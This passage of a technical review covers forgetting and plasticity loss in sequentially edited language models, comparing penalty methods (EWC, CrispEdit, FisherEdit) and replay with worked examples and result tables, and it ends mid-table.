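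Other researchers have tested the first-order approximation more directly. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) examined 14 language tasks and found that a kernel could often describe training when the task was phrased as a prompt. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. For each fact the model should keep, they tracked the margin, the difference in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong answer. A first-order model predicted almost perfectly how small parameter changes would affect these margins, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998.

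The first-order approximation still failed to predict forgetting over a whole training run. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact required a parameter change about 18 times larger than the largest one for which Su and Zhang had checked the approximation. Its sensitivities also change during training. For some facts, these changes were too small to eliminate the fact's margin, and the models never forgot any of those facts in 44,976 checks, which included runs that made CounterFact edits. But only 31% of the tested facts met this condition, and the models also retained many of the others.

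The kernel account explains even less well what a model forgets after learning a whole task. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned language models on up to 142 tasks and measured the damage to thousands of upstream examples. On OLMo-1B, a model with public training data, the inner product of gradients had a correlation of only 0.06 with actual forgetting, and similarity of wording was no better. In the OLMo models, however, a single vulnerability score for each document, scaled by how damaging each task was, explained more than half of the variation. This suggests that some documents are easy to forget whatever the model learns next. Newer and more capable models showed less simple patterns.

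Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, extend the kernel derivation to individual tokens in modern language models and distinguish two kinds of damage. In collision, a few updates conflict strongly with what the model predicts now. In erosion, many weak conflicts push in the same direction until they change the model's behaviour. They identify the updates likely to cause collision with a quantity they call token energy:

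E = 1 − 2p_y + Σ_v p_v²

where p_y is the probability of the required token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model gives 95% to a wrong token and 1% to the right one, E is about 1.88, close to its maximum of 2. If it gives 40% to a wrong token, 30% to the right one and spreads the rest thinly, E is about 0.65.

Ren and colleagues reduced collision by leaving out tokens with an energy above 1.5 or 1.8, which had little effect on how well the models learned a new task. This would be a poor solution for model editing, because it leaves out the kind of update needed to correct a confident mistake.

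In their example of erosion, the model should answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. Training it on school mathematics, where solutions begin with phrases such as "To solve this", gradually made it less likely to begin its answers with a letter. Leaving out high-energy tokens barely helped, but using a different answer format for the mathematics preserved much more of the old behaviour. A long stream of edits that all have short factual answers could plausibly cause erosion in the same way.

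A wrong answer after an update does not prove that the earlier learning is gone. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences generated without some of its rules. The models quickly stopped showing the old behaviour, but the internal representations that supported it deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. This fits the rapid relearning that Hetherington and Seidenberg saw in much older networks. "Overwriting" therefore describes what plain sequential fine-tuning does to a model's answers better than what it does to all the information stored in the weights.

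### When a network stops learning

A network that has trained for a long time on changing data may also become worse at learning anything new, even if it doesn't need to remember the old data. Researchers call this loss of plasticity.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated this loss with a long series of equally difficult tasks. In each task, a network trained on 1,200 images to distinguish two classes, such as cats and houses, and was then tested on 200 other images. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, and with some learning rates their performance improved at first. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear model or worse.

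In another experiment, an image classifier received five new categories at a time until it had 100. It kept training on the old categories, so forgetting could not explain why it ended up 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. The same problem appeared in a simulated ant-like robot learning to walk. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the robot adapted less and less well. Even with constant friction, its performance collapsed after about 3 million steps.

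In these networks, many units had become almost inactive or duplicated one another, and the weights had often grown. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the loss of learning ability by resetting a few of the least-used units to random values during training. In the image classifier, they reset about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases. Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, made the problem worse.

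These networks were small, and the training was far longer than a typical sequence of edits. Each of the two-category image tasks took 3,000 updates, so 2,000 tasks took 6 million. At 30 updates per correction, as in the FLAN-T5 experiments, 20,000 corrections would take only 600,000 updates.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested for plasticity loss in GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. The models trained on eight languages in rotation, switching after every 5 billion tokens. After each full rotation, the researchers trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, to test how quickly it could learn. All the models eventually learned more slowly. The two smallest slowed right after the first rotation, while the 83-million-parameter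 model slowed only after the seventh.

They estimated when the decline begins as

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.827

where T is the number of 5-billion-token training blocks and P is the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, this gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. The estimate extrapolates well beyond the models they tested, but it agrees with earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after about 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. The three smallest models also lost plasticity when the languages were mixed together throughout, so abrupt changes in the data are not the only cause.

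Corrections add very little to these totals. Ten thousand edits of 50 tokens each, with 30 steps per edit, amount to 15 million tokens of training. On this evidence, a deployed model is more likely to lose plasticity during pretraining than during later corrections.

Ren and colleagues, however, found slower learning after much less training. They trained language models on about 100 million tokens of biomedical text from PubMed and regularly tested how easily the models could learn other tasks, including mathematics and programming. Learning became slower on those tasks but not on more PubMed text. They traced part of the problem to the readout, the last matrix in the model, which converts its internal representation into logits. During training, error signals must pass back through this matrix to reach the earlier layers. They measured how much of the signal gets through as

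R = average of ‖Wᵀg‖² / ‖g‖²

where W is the readout matrix and g is the error signal at the logits. R fell for the other tasks as PubMed training went on. Restoring the original readout recovered some of the lost ability to learn, and it helped most where R had fallen furthest. A narrow stream of corrections might have a similar effect on a model's ability to learn other kinds of correction, though 100 million tokens is still several times more training than the 10,000 edits in the example above.

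Experiments on long edit streams mostly show a failure of stability. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) made 1,000 edits in sequence with five combinations of model and method. In three of them, including one that used LoRA fine-tuning with aggressive settings, accuracy on MMLU fell to between 21% and 28%, about the level of guessing, while edit success stayed at 100%.

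Other streams also end with low edit success, which is harder to interpret because the model may have forgotten earlier edits or become unable to learn new ones. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that the editors MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, with edit success and general capability declining together. Batch editing still worked with 10,000 edits, so the model had room for them all, just as the two-weight model had room for both of its corrections.

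Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, separated these possibilities by testing the same later edits with and without the earlier ones. They made up to 20,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using editors that rescale each gradient using running averages from all the edits so far. The later edits worked better when the model had already received the earlier ones, whereas loss of plasticity would have made them work worse. Performance collapsed without the rescaling, and the result may not hold for plain fine-tuning. A direct test would compare the number of gradient steps plain fine-tuning needs for the 10,000th correction with the number it needs to make the same correction in the original model.

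## Limiting how far and in which directions the weights move

Penalty methods add the term for earlier answers that plain sequential fine-tuning lacks, without training on any old examples. The penalised loss for update t is

L_t(θ) + λR(θ)

where L_t is the loss on the new edits, R is a penalty that grows as the weights move away from their previous values θ_{t−1}, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. With λ = 0, this is plain fine-tuning. With a very large λ, the weights hardly move and the reported errors remain.

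The plain squared-distance penalty, also known as L2 regularisation, treats all weights alike:

R(θ) = Σ_i (θ_i − θ_{t−1,i})²

The penalty grows with the square of each weight's distance from its previous value and treats all weights equally. In the two-weight model, the first correction left the weights at (1, 0), and the second requires an output of 0 for x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Minimising the squared error plus this penalty moves the weights in the same direction as plain gradient descent, but only 1/(1 + λ) of the way. With λ = 1, the output for x₂ falls from 0.6 to 0.3 instead of 0, and the output for x₁ falls from 1 to 0.82 instead of 0.64, so the penalty halves both the second correction and the damage to the first. No value of λ leads to (1, −0.75), the weights that satisfy both corrections.

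In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) saw a similar trade-off in a network trained to recognize handwritten digits whose pixels were shuffled differently for each task. The squared-distance penalty greatly reduced forgetting, but it also kept the network from learning the second task properly.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), uses stiffer springs for the weights that matter more to what the model already does. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, derives it from a Taylor expansion. Let L_A be the loss on the old data and θ* the weights that minimise it. Close to θ*,

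L_A(θ) ≈ L_A(θ*) + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction. The expansion has no first-derivative term because the gradient is zero at a minimum. θ* and H are therefore enough to estimate how much a change in the weights would raise the old loss, even after the old data has been deleted. Adding this estimate to the new loss approximates training on the old and new data together.

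The Hessian of a large network is too expensive to compute, so EWC uses the Fisher information instead. For weight i, this is

F_i = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ_i)²

over old inputs x, with each answer y drawn from the model's own predictions at θ*. If a small change in a weight would noticeably alter the probabilities of the model's answers, its F_i is large. If the change would make no difference, F_i is zero. Near a minimum, the Fisher information matches the second derivative of the loss, but computing it takes only first derivatives, which ordinary training already produces. It is also never negative, so the penalty can't reward a weight for moving away. The EWC penalty is

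R(θ) = Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

with λ absorbing the factor of ½ and the number of old examples. Moving a weight with F_i = 4 by 0.1 costs as much as moving a weight with F_i = 0.01 by 2.

For a deployed model, the old data would be a sample of upstream data. Developers could discard it after calculating the F_i.

With EWC, the digit network learned many shuffled versions in a row with only a modest rise in errors. In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found that EWC led to significantly less forgetting than plain training, though the network learned new tasks slightly less efficiently. Kirkpatrick's group also trained one network on ten Atari games in alternation and scored it on a scale where 10 means human level on every game. With plain training, the network never scored above 1. With EWC, it learned several games, although it did worse than ten separate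 networks would have.

To see why, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise that mostly spared the high-Fisher weights did less harm than noise spread evenly, so Fisher information does partly reflect importance. But noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect according to the Fisher estimate did as much harm as the noise that mostly spared the high-Fisher weights, so the estimate had wrongly marked some changes as safe. Weighting by importance also doesn't guarantee better results than the plain penalty, which preserved more upstream accuracy than EWC in Lin and colleagues' refinement stream.

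### Weights that matter in combination

EWC solves the two-weight example. If the model's output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the Fisher matrix for an input x is xxᵀ. For x₁ = (1, 0), this is diag(1, 0), because only the first weight affects the output. The penalty is then λ(w₁ − 1)², which leaves the second weight free to change. The second correction moves the second weight to −0.75 while the first stays at 1, so both outputs are correct for any value of λ.

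This works so well because x₁ lies exactly along one of the weights. Suppose the two inputs change places, so that x₁ = (0.6, 0.8) should give 1 and x₂ = (1, 0) should give 0. Their lengths and overlap are the same as before. The first correction takes the weights from zero to (0.6, 0.8), and the weights that satisfy both corrections are now (0, 1.25). The Fisher matrix for x₁ is

[ 0.36  0.48 ]
[ 0.48  0.64 ]

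The off-diagonal entries show that the two weights can compensate for each other. Lowering the first by 0.6 reduces the output for x₁ by 0.36, and raising the second by 0.45 restores it. A penalty based on the whole matrix adds nothing for this combined move, so the model reaches (0, 1.25).

EWC, however, normally keeps only the diagonal entries, 0.36 and 0.64, so it penalizes changes to each weight separately. The second weight stays at 0.8 because x₂ doesn't use it and the penalty discourages changing it. With λ = 1, the first weight settles at about 0.16. The output for x₂ is then 0.16 instead of 0, and the output for x₁ is 0.74 instead of 1. A smaller λ brings the output for x₂ closer to 0, but the output for x₁ then approaches 0.64, the value it would have with no penalty.

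Methods that keep only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix usually do so because the full matrix is too large. Even for BART-base, it would have about 19 quadrillion entries. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025), an overview of the field, describes one intermediate option, by Ritter and colleagues, that keeps a separate block for each part of the network and stores each block as a product of smaller matrices.

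### Corrections that the model already fits

As a shortcut, many implementations of EWC calculate F_i from the recorded right answer instead of sampling answers from the model's predictions. This version, the empirical Fisher, is a particular problem for edits because it depends on how wrong the model still is. In the two-weight example, the model fits x₁ perfectly after the first correction, so the gradient of its loss is zero, and so is the empirical Fisher. The second correction then does as much damage as it would with no penalty.

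*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that this is a general problem. Each example contributes to the importance scores in proportion to the squared size of its loss gradient at the model's outputs. If a model is choosing between two tokens, an example whose right answer has a probability of 99% contributes 1/2,500 as much as one at 50%. Sampling answers from the model's predictions, instead of using the right answers, reduces this ratio to about 25. Edits are an extreme case because each update trains on them until the model gives the required answer. Mislabelled examples have the opposite problem, because their high loss lets them dominate the scores.

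Wiest's correction divides each example's contribution by that squared gradient size plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. On ImageNet-R, an image-classification benchmark, it raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points over ordinary EWC (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). An example with exactly zero error still gets no protection because of the constant, so it would be safer to stop training on an edit slightly before the loss reaches zero.

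### Adding up importance over many updates

The original EWC adds another penalty after each task, centred on the weights at that point. After 1,000 updates, it would need 1,000 saved copies of the model's weights and importance scores. Huszár objects that this counts early data more than once. The weights after the second task already reflect a penalty for moving away from the first task's solution, so a penalty centred on them protects the first task too. He adds that tuning λ separately for each task could hide this bias in experiments.

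His version has one penalty, centred on the latest weights, and adds up the Fisher information from all earlier tasks. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, named their variant online EWC and introduced a decay factor ρ:

S_t = ρS_{t−1} + F_t

S_t is the running sum that sets how strongly the next update is penalized for moving each weight. It takes up as much memory as one copy of the weights, however long the sequence. With a decay factor of ρ = 1, a hundred similar updates make the penalty a hundred times as strong, and the model eventually can't learn new corrections. With ρ = 0.9, the penalty levels off at ten times that of one update, which leaves the model more able to learn, but earlier corrections are less protected because an update from twenty steps ago keeps only 12% of its original influence on the penalty.

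Schwarz and colleagues point out two other drawbacks. Once the centre moves to the latest weights, nothing pulls the model back towards the weights that worked best for older tasks, so it remembers those tasks less well. The Fisher information may also be out of date after many updates, because it describes the network at the time of measurement. Schwarz and colleagues rescale each task's Fisher information before adding it, because its raw size can vary greatly for reasons unrelated to importance. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) also rescales it, but uses ρ = 1 to keep every earlier contribution in full.

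### CrispEdit: removing the risky part of each step

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, replace the penalty with a constraint. They want the lowest loss on the edits among all weights that keep the model's capabilities almost unchanged:

minimise L_edit(θ), subject to d(L_cap(θ), L_cap(θ₀)) ≤ ε

L_cap is the loss on a capability dataset (here, Wikipedia text), θ₀ is the original weights, d is a distance measure, and ε is a small tolerance. Checking this condition directly at every training step would take a lot of computation, because the capability dataset is usually much larger than the set of edits.

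As in EWC, a second-order expansion removes the need to keep returning to the data. If θ₀ minimised L_cap, the constraint would become

(θ − θ₀)ᵀ H (θ − θ₀) ≤ ε

But developers rarely train language models all the way to a minimum, and Wikipedia text only stands in for the original training data. The gradient of L_cap at θ₀ is therefore not zero. Ikram's group deals with this by measuring distance with a Bregman divergence. For one example, with ℓ as the loss and f_θ(x) as the model's outputs, this is

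D = ℓ(f_θ(x)) − ℓ(f_θ₀(x)) − ∇ℓ(f_θ₀(x)) · (f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x))

The last term subtracts the change in loss that the slope at the old outputs would predict. This leaves only the effect of curvature, so D starts at zero with a zero gradient even if the model could still improve. For the usual language-model loss, D equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the new predictions have moved from the old ones. Its second-order expansion is

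D ≈ ½(θ − θ₀)ᵀ G (θ − θ₀), with G = average of Jᵀ H_out J

J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and H_out is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. G, the Gauss–Newton matrix, equals the full Fisher matrix for this loss, so CrispEdit and EWC start from the same measure of which weight changes matter.

CrispEdit splits G into eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions in weight space, each with an eigenvalue that gives its curvature. It ranks the directions by curvature and protects the fewest top-ranked ones that together account for a share γ of the total. At every training step, it removes the part of the edit gradient that lies in the protected directions and applies the rest. In the two-weight example with the inputs swapped, the only direction with any curvature is x₁ = (0.6, 0.8). The gradient for the new correction points along (1,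 0), and removing its x₁ component leaves (0.64, −0.48). Moving along this line takes the weights from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.25), which satisfies both corrections.

G would be impossibly large for a language model. One of the layers that CrispEdit changes in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so its share of G alone has about 3.4 quadrillion entries. A standard technique called K-FAC approximates this block as a Kronecker product of two small matrices,

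G ≈ A ⊗ S

where A records how the layer's inputs vary together and S does the same for the gradients at its outputs. Storing both takes about 222 million numbers. Each eigenvalue of the product is an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of S. If the eigenvalues are 10 and 0.1 for A and 5 and 0.01 for S, the four combinations have curvatures of 50, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001. The first makes up 98.8% of the total, so γ = 0.9 protects that combination and leaves the other three open to edits. CrispEdit rotates the gradient into these combinations, sets the protected entries to zero and rotates it back, without ever constructing the large matrix. AlphaEdit, which looks only at the layer's inputs, is a more restrictive special case.

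Ikram's group tested the approximations in a network small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian, training it on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing. Projections based on G and on K-FAC gave nearly as good a trade-off between the two tasks as the exact Hessian, while a projection based only on the layers' inputs did worse.

For a stream of edits, CrispEdit-Seq updates the protected directions after each round of 100 edits. It starts with A and S from the capability data, then calculates the same matrices for each round's edits and adds them to running averages. The next round therefore avoids directions that matter to either the original capabilities or the earlier edits. This works much like the running sum in online EWC, and the method doesn't need to store the edits.

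When Ikram's group calculated the matrices from the answer tokens alone, reliability fell from 71.1% to 12%, even with larger rounds, so they included the prompt tokens. They suspect that K-FAC's assumption of independent tokens caused the drop. Another possible cause, based on Wiest's argument, is that the model predicts the answer tokens almost perfectly after training, so they contribute very little to the importance estimate.

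### What CrispEdit achieved

Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them with free generation under the WILD protocol. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Score after 3,000 edits (%) | ZsRE edit success | ZsRE, GSM8K | CounterFact edit success | CounterFact, GSM8K | WikiBigEdit edit success | WikiBigEdit, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.1 | 73.5 | 1.2 | 73.5 | 9.3 | 73.5 |
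| Fine-tuning, batch | 46.8 | 50.0 | 12.3 | 18.0 | 23.3 | 59.0 |
| CrispEdit, batch | 80.5 | 76.0 | 79.4 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 74.0 |
| Fine-tuning, sequential | 3.6 | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.0 | 13.4 | 29.5 |
| CrispEdit-Seq | 71.1 | 74.0 | 66.5 | 73.0 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

CrispEdit-Seq retained most of the edits without noticeably harming the model's mathematical ability, while sequential fine-tuning lost nearly all of the edits. Each capability score comes from only 200 questions, so the small apparent gains over the unedited model are probably noise. Fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer on the whole batch did much better than these fine-tuning baselines, reaching 69.5% on ZsRE, with GSM8K at 75.5%.

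The gap between the batch and sequential versions depends on the prompt. The edit success scores in the table come from prompts that begin with an instruction to answer the question. Without the instruction, CrispEdit-Seq did better than the batch version on all three datasets, scoring 72.8% to 57.4% on ZsRE. The sequential version was slower, taking about 44 minutes on ZsRE compared with 4. With 10,000 ZsRE edits in one batch, CrispEdit still had an edit success of 77.4%, but this doesn't show how the sequential version would perform on a stream of that length.

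Results were weaker on the much smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. On ZsRE, edit success was 77.8% for the batch version and 55.5% for the sequential one. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 48.3% to 32.8% with the batch version and 39.5% with the sequential one. A smaller model may have fewer directions in which an edit can safely move the weights.

### FisherEdit and the case for a softer penalty

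Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, argue that hard projection removes parts of the update that the edit needs, along with the parts that would disturb protected knowledge. In AlphaEdit, they found that the projection at its default setting removed so little that switching it off hardly changed the results over most of the range they tested. When they made it remove more, locality improved but edit success and generalisation fell sharply. AlphaEdit's ordinary penalty on the size of each update did make a large difference. When they made it very weak, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude over the sequence of edits and performance collapsed.

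FisherEdit therefore uses no projection. For each layer it edits, it looks for the change Δ in the weight matrix that minimises

‖ΔK₁ − E‖² + ‖ΔK_p‖² + λ Σ_{ij} F_ij Δ_ij²

K₁ contains the layer's inputs for the new edits, and E contains the changes to its outputs that would produce the required answers. K_p contains the inputs for all earlier edits. The first term makes the new edits, the second discourages changes to the earlier ones, and the third is the EWC penalty. All three are quadratic in Δ, so an exact formula gives the best Δ, and the method needs gradient descent only to find the target outputs.

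FisherEdit's third term is derived from the same KL divergence as CrispEdit, but keeps only the diagonal of the resulting matrix. This approximation affects only the protection of the model's general behaviour, because the second term, which protects earlier edits, takes combinations of weights into account. In the swapped two-weight example, the second term would be (x₁ · Δ)², which allows a change in one weight to compensate for a change in the other.

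FisherEdit calculates the importance values F_ij once, from 1,000 MMLU questions. Updating them after every batch gave slightly worse scores and added about 95 seconds per 100 edits. After 1,000 edits, 72–75% of the weights originally in the top tenth by importance were still in the top tenth, so the original estimate had not become badly outdated.

The main test applied about 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The table gives the average of edit success, generalisation and locality.

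| Average score (%) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 54.9 | 58.8 | 74.1 |
| AlphaEdit, default setting | 87.7 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| AlphaEdit, best of four penalty strengths | 88.5 | 77.3 | 83.1 |
| FisherEdit | 88.8 | 79.2 | 84.1 |

FisherEdit's advantage over a well-tuned AlphaEdit is small, especially on Llama. Replacing every F_ij with 1, which turns the third term into a plain squared-distance penalty, left edit success on Llama unchanged and lowered locality from 75.7% to 72.2%. So importance weighting helps, but the other two terms and a plain penalty account for most of the method's performance. FisherEdit has a clearer advantage in preparation time, which is 18 minutes compared with almost 11 hours for AlphaEdit. However, its store of earlier inputs grows with every batch, and each new update takes more computation.

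### Soft penalties and hard constraints

CrispEdit's results partly support the objection to hard projection. On ZsRE, raising γ from 0.7 to 0.99 protected more directions and cut edit success from 80.5% to 37.8%, while general capability barely changed. But a moderate projection gave much higher edit success than fine-tuning without projection, which reached 46.8%. Removing some of the edit's signal can help because a damaged model often can't state an answer properly even when it has learned it. In one example, the model fine-tuned without projection repeated "endangered species" over and over, while the one fine-tuned with projection still wrote normally. CrispEdit's projection clearly has a large effect, whereas AlphaEdit's default projection may have very little.

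The two approaches are also similar. As λ grows, a penalty based on the full matrix G increasingly confines the weights to directions with no curvature, which is what a projection does. CrispEdit also has a parameter to tune, γ. Its best value was 0.7 on ZsRE and 0.9 on CounterFact, and the sequential version used values of 0.995 or more with a far smaller capability dataset. The projection does not enforce the tolerance ε, because it does not limit how far the weights can move in the unprotected directions. CrispEdit relies on a small number of training steps and early stopping to limit that distance, whereas a penalty limits it directly.

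The published scores don't show which method is better. FisherEdit was not tested against CrispEdit, and its 99.9% edit success on Llama measures only how often the new answer became more probable than the old one. CrispEdit-Seq scored 99.5% on CounterFact with teacher forcing but 66.5% with free generation, so FisherEdit's score could drop similarly with free generation. For now, CrispEdit has better evidence that its edits appear in the text the model generates.

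A soft penalty has a clear advantage over a hard projection when a new correction contradicts an old one, as when a company changes its chief executive twice. In the original two-weight example, suppose that x₁ = (1, 0) should now give 0 instead of 1. The whole gradient lies in the protected direction, so a hard projection removes all of it and the model can never learn the new answer. EWC with λ = 0.1 lowers the output to 0.09. Huszár's note also suggests keeping a separate penalty for each dataset and dropping the one that no longer applies, but storage then grows with every update, which the running sum was meant to avoid.

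## Replaying earlier examples

Replay puts old examples back into the loss. At update t, developers draw a small set R_t from a memory of stored examples and train the model on R_t together with the new errors E_t:

L_t(θ) = −Σ_{(x, y) ∈ E_t ∪ R_t} log p_θ(y | x)

In the two-weight model, replaying x₁ while correcting x₂ leads gradient descent to (1, −0.75), the weights that satisfy both corrections. Replay also works with the inputs swapped, where diagonal EWC fell short, because it doesn't need an estimate of which weights matter. But developers have to store old examples and use extra computation to train on them at each update.

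Replay can handle a correction that contradicts an earlier one, as long as the memory is up to date. If x₁ should now give 0 instead of 1, developers can delete the old example before training. If they leave it in, the squared error is smallest at an output of 0.5 rather than 0.

### Choosing what to replay

A memory usually holds far more examples than an update can use. Random replay draws a few of them with equal probability. Maximally interfered replay, which Aljundi and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for the examples that the coming update would damage most:

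1. Draw a random pool of candidates from the memory.
2. Fine-tune a copy of f_{t−1} on the new errors alone. This gives a trial model, f̂_t.
3. For each candidate, calculate how much the loss has risen: loss(f̂_t) − loss(f_{t−1}).
4. Discard the trial model, and train f_{t−1} on the new errors plus the candidates with the largest rises.

Lin and colleagues added a variant called MaxLoss, which ranks candidates by loss(f̂_t) alone. Suppose the trial update raises the loss on one candidate from 0.1 to 0.9 and on another from 1.5 to 1.6. Maximally interfered replay ranks the first higher because its loss rose more, while MaxLoss ranks the second higher because its loss after the update is greater. MaxLoss therefore also replays old examples that the model never learned well.

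Lin and colleagues keep two memories, one that holds the upstream data and one that starts empty and receives each new batch of errors. They separate the two because upstream examples greatly outnumber errors, so a random sample from a single memory would contain few past errors. For example, if a single memory held 90,000 upstream examples and 3,000 errors, a random sample of 32 would contain about one error.

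They also changed the order of training. As they describe it, ordinary experience replay fine-tunes the model on the replayed examples first and then on the new ones. They got better results by mixing the two sets.

### Results on a drifting stream of questions

In their 2022 experiment, Lin and colleagues compared these methods using 100 batches of questions and BART-base, a tiny model by current standards. They write that the unfamiliar questions came from the five datasets other than SQuAD in the MRQA benchmark, but they name only four. The fifth is almost certainly NewsQA, because they cite the paper that introduced it as the source for TriviaQA.

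Each method was tuned on 32 streams and tested on 8 others, with five random seeds for each. After tuning, plain fine-tuning made 20 passes over each error batch. The replay methods added 32 old examples, either at every update or at every third one. In the table, the first column of scores shows averages over the stream, and the other columns show final values.

| Score (%) | Errors fixed at once | Upstream retention | Online retention | Cumulative success | Held-out accuracy | Overall |
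|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.0 | 80.3 | 36.1 | 35.4 | 31.3 | 45.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 97.4 | 66.2 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 48.9 | 61.6 |
| Squared-distance penalty | 97.2 | 71.1 | 83.6 | 54.5 | 51.2 | 65.1 |
| Online EWC | 97.5 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 53.7 | 53.3 | 65.3 |
| Random replay, every third update | 97.1 | 72.5 | 87.3 | 54.1 | 52.7 | 66.6 |
| Random replay, every update | 96.7 | 78.1 | 86.5 | 55.3 | 52.7 | 68.2 |
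| Maximally interfered replay, 256 candidates | 96.6 | 79.5 | 90.4 | 55.9 | 51.3 | 69.3 |
| MaxLoss, 1,024 candidates | 96.6 | 80.7 | 91.0 | 55.9 | 50.8 | 69.6 |
| Maximally interfered replay plus squared-distance penalty | 96.2 | 79.5 | 90.0 | 57.5 | 52.7 | 69.9 |

Every method fixed nearly all errors immediately, so the methods differed in how much the models retained. By the end of the stream, the plainly fine-tuned model failed on more than a fifth of the questions it had already seen. The two penalties helped more with the stream's questions than with the upstream data, while frequent replay helped with both. MaxLoss finished with a slightly higher score than the unedited model on upstream data and answered 91% of the earlier questions correctly.

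Choosing which examples to replay helped less over the whole stream than the final scores suggest. Averaged over all 100 batches, random replay at every update had an overall score of 68.3%, the same as maximally interfered replay and slightly above MaxLoss. It also had higher average upstream retention than either. The two selective methods improved towards the end, and Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that they would have kept improving on a longer stream. They also need more compute, because the trial update trains on every error batch an extra time.

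Of the two selective methods, MaxLoss improved when the pool grew from 256 to 1,024 candidates, but online retention with maximally interfered replay fell from 90.4% to 87.9%. This drop conflicts with that method's original tests on handwritten digits. Lin and colleagues conclude that the rise in loss is a less stable guide for choosing examples than the loss itself, at least for a harder task like question answering.

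No way of choosing examples was consistently best when the stream changed and the methods weren't retuned. Random replay did best when the main source of questions changed very often or very rarely, while MaxLoss did best when each batch contained more questions from minor sources. However, every replay method had a higher final overall score than plain fine-tuning and EWC in all five kinds of stream tested.

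EWC had the best final score on held-out questions, 53.3%, and Lin and colleagues suggest that replay might limit how well a model generalises to future data. The evidence for this is weak, because random replay finished only 0.6 points behind, and its average score over the stream matched or slightly exceeded EWC's, depending on how often it replayed examples.

Models refined with penalties made predictions similar to those of the plainly fine-tuned model, while models refined with replay made quite different ones, so Lin and colleagues tried combining the two approaches. The combination of maximally interfered replay and a squared-distance penalty had the best overall score, mainly because it answered more new questions correctly as they arrived.

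For comparison, they also trained the original model once on all its errors from the stream, together with a sample of upstream data. That model scored 83.8% on upstream data, 93.8% on the stream's questions and 56.2% on held-out ones. The best sequential method for each measure scored about 3 points lower. However, joint training doesn't help users who ask questions during the stream, because it can't start until all the errors have been collected.

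### Forecasting which examples a correction will damage

A trial update reveals damage only among the candidates in the pool. Checking every upstream example would mean running the updated model on all of them after each correction. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren forecast the damage instead. Besides the simplified kernel, they trained a second forecaster, which is harder to interpret but worked better. It converts each example and its answer into a vector h, and estimates the probability that correcting example i will make the model forget upstream example j as

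P = σ(h_i · h_j + b_j)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The term b_j reflects how often corrections damage example j in general, and the inner product adjusts this for the particular correction. If 2% of past corrections damaged example j, b_j is about −3.9. With an inner product of 0 the forecast stays at 2%, and with an inner product of 4 it rises to 53%.

To get training data, they fixed many errors separately, starting from the original model each time, and recorded which upstream answers changed from right to wrong. The network that produces the vectors was a copy of BART0 in the experiments on BART0, and the smallest FLAN-T5 in those on larger FLAN-T5 models. The vectors for upstream examples have to be computed only once. After that, forecasting the damage to 3,600 examples took about 1/6,700 of the computation needed to check them with the updated FLAN-T5-Large.

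Jin and Ren then corrected a series of errors one at a time, with 30 gradient steps for each. After every ten steps, or every five for the largest model, they replayed a few upstream examples. They used LoRA for the largest model and trained all the weights of the other two. The table gives the share of correct upstream answers lost by the end.

| Correct upstream answers lost (%) | BART0 (400 million parameters) | FLAN-T5-Large (780 million) | FLAN-T5-3B |
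|---|---|---|---|
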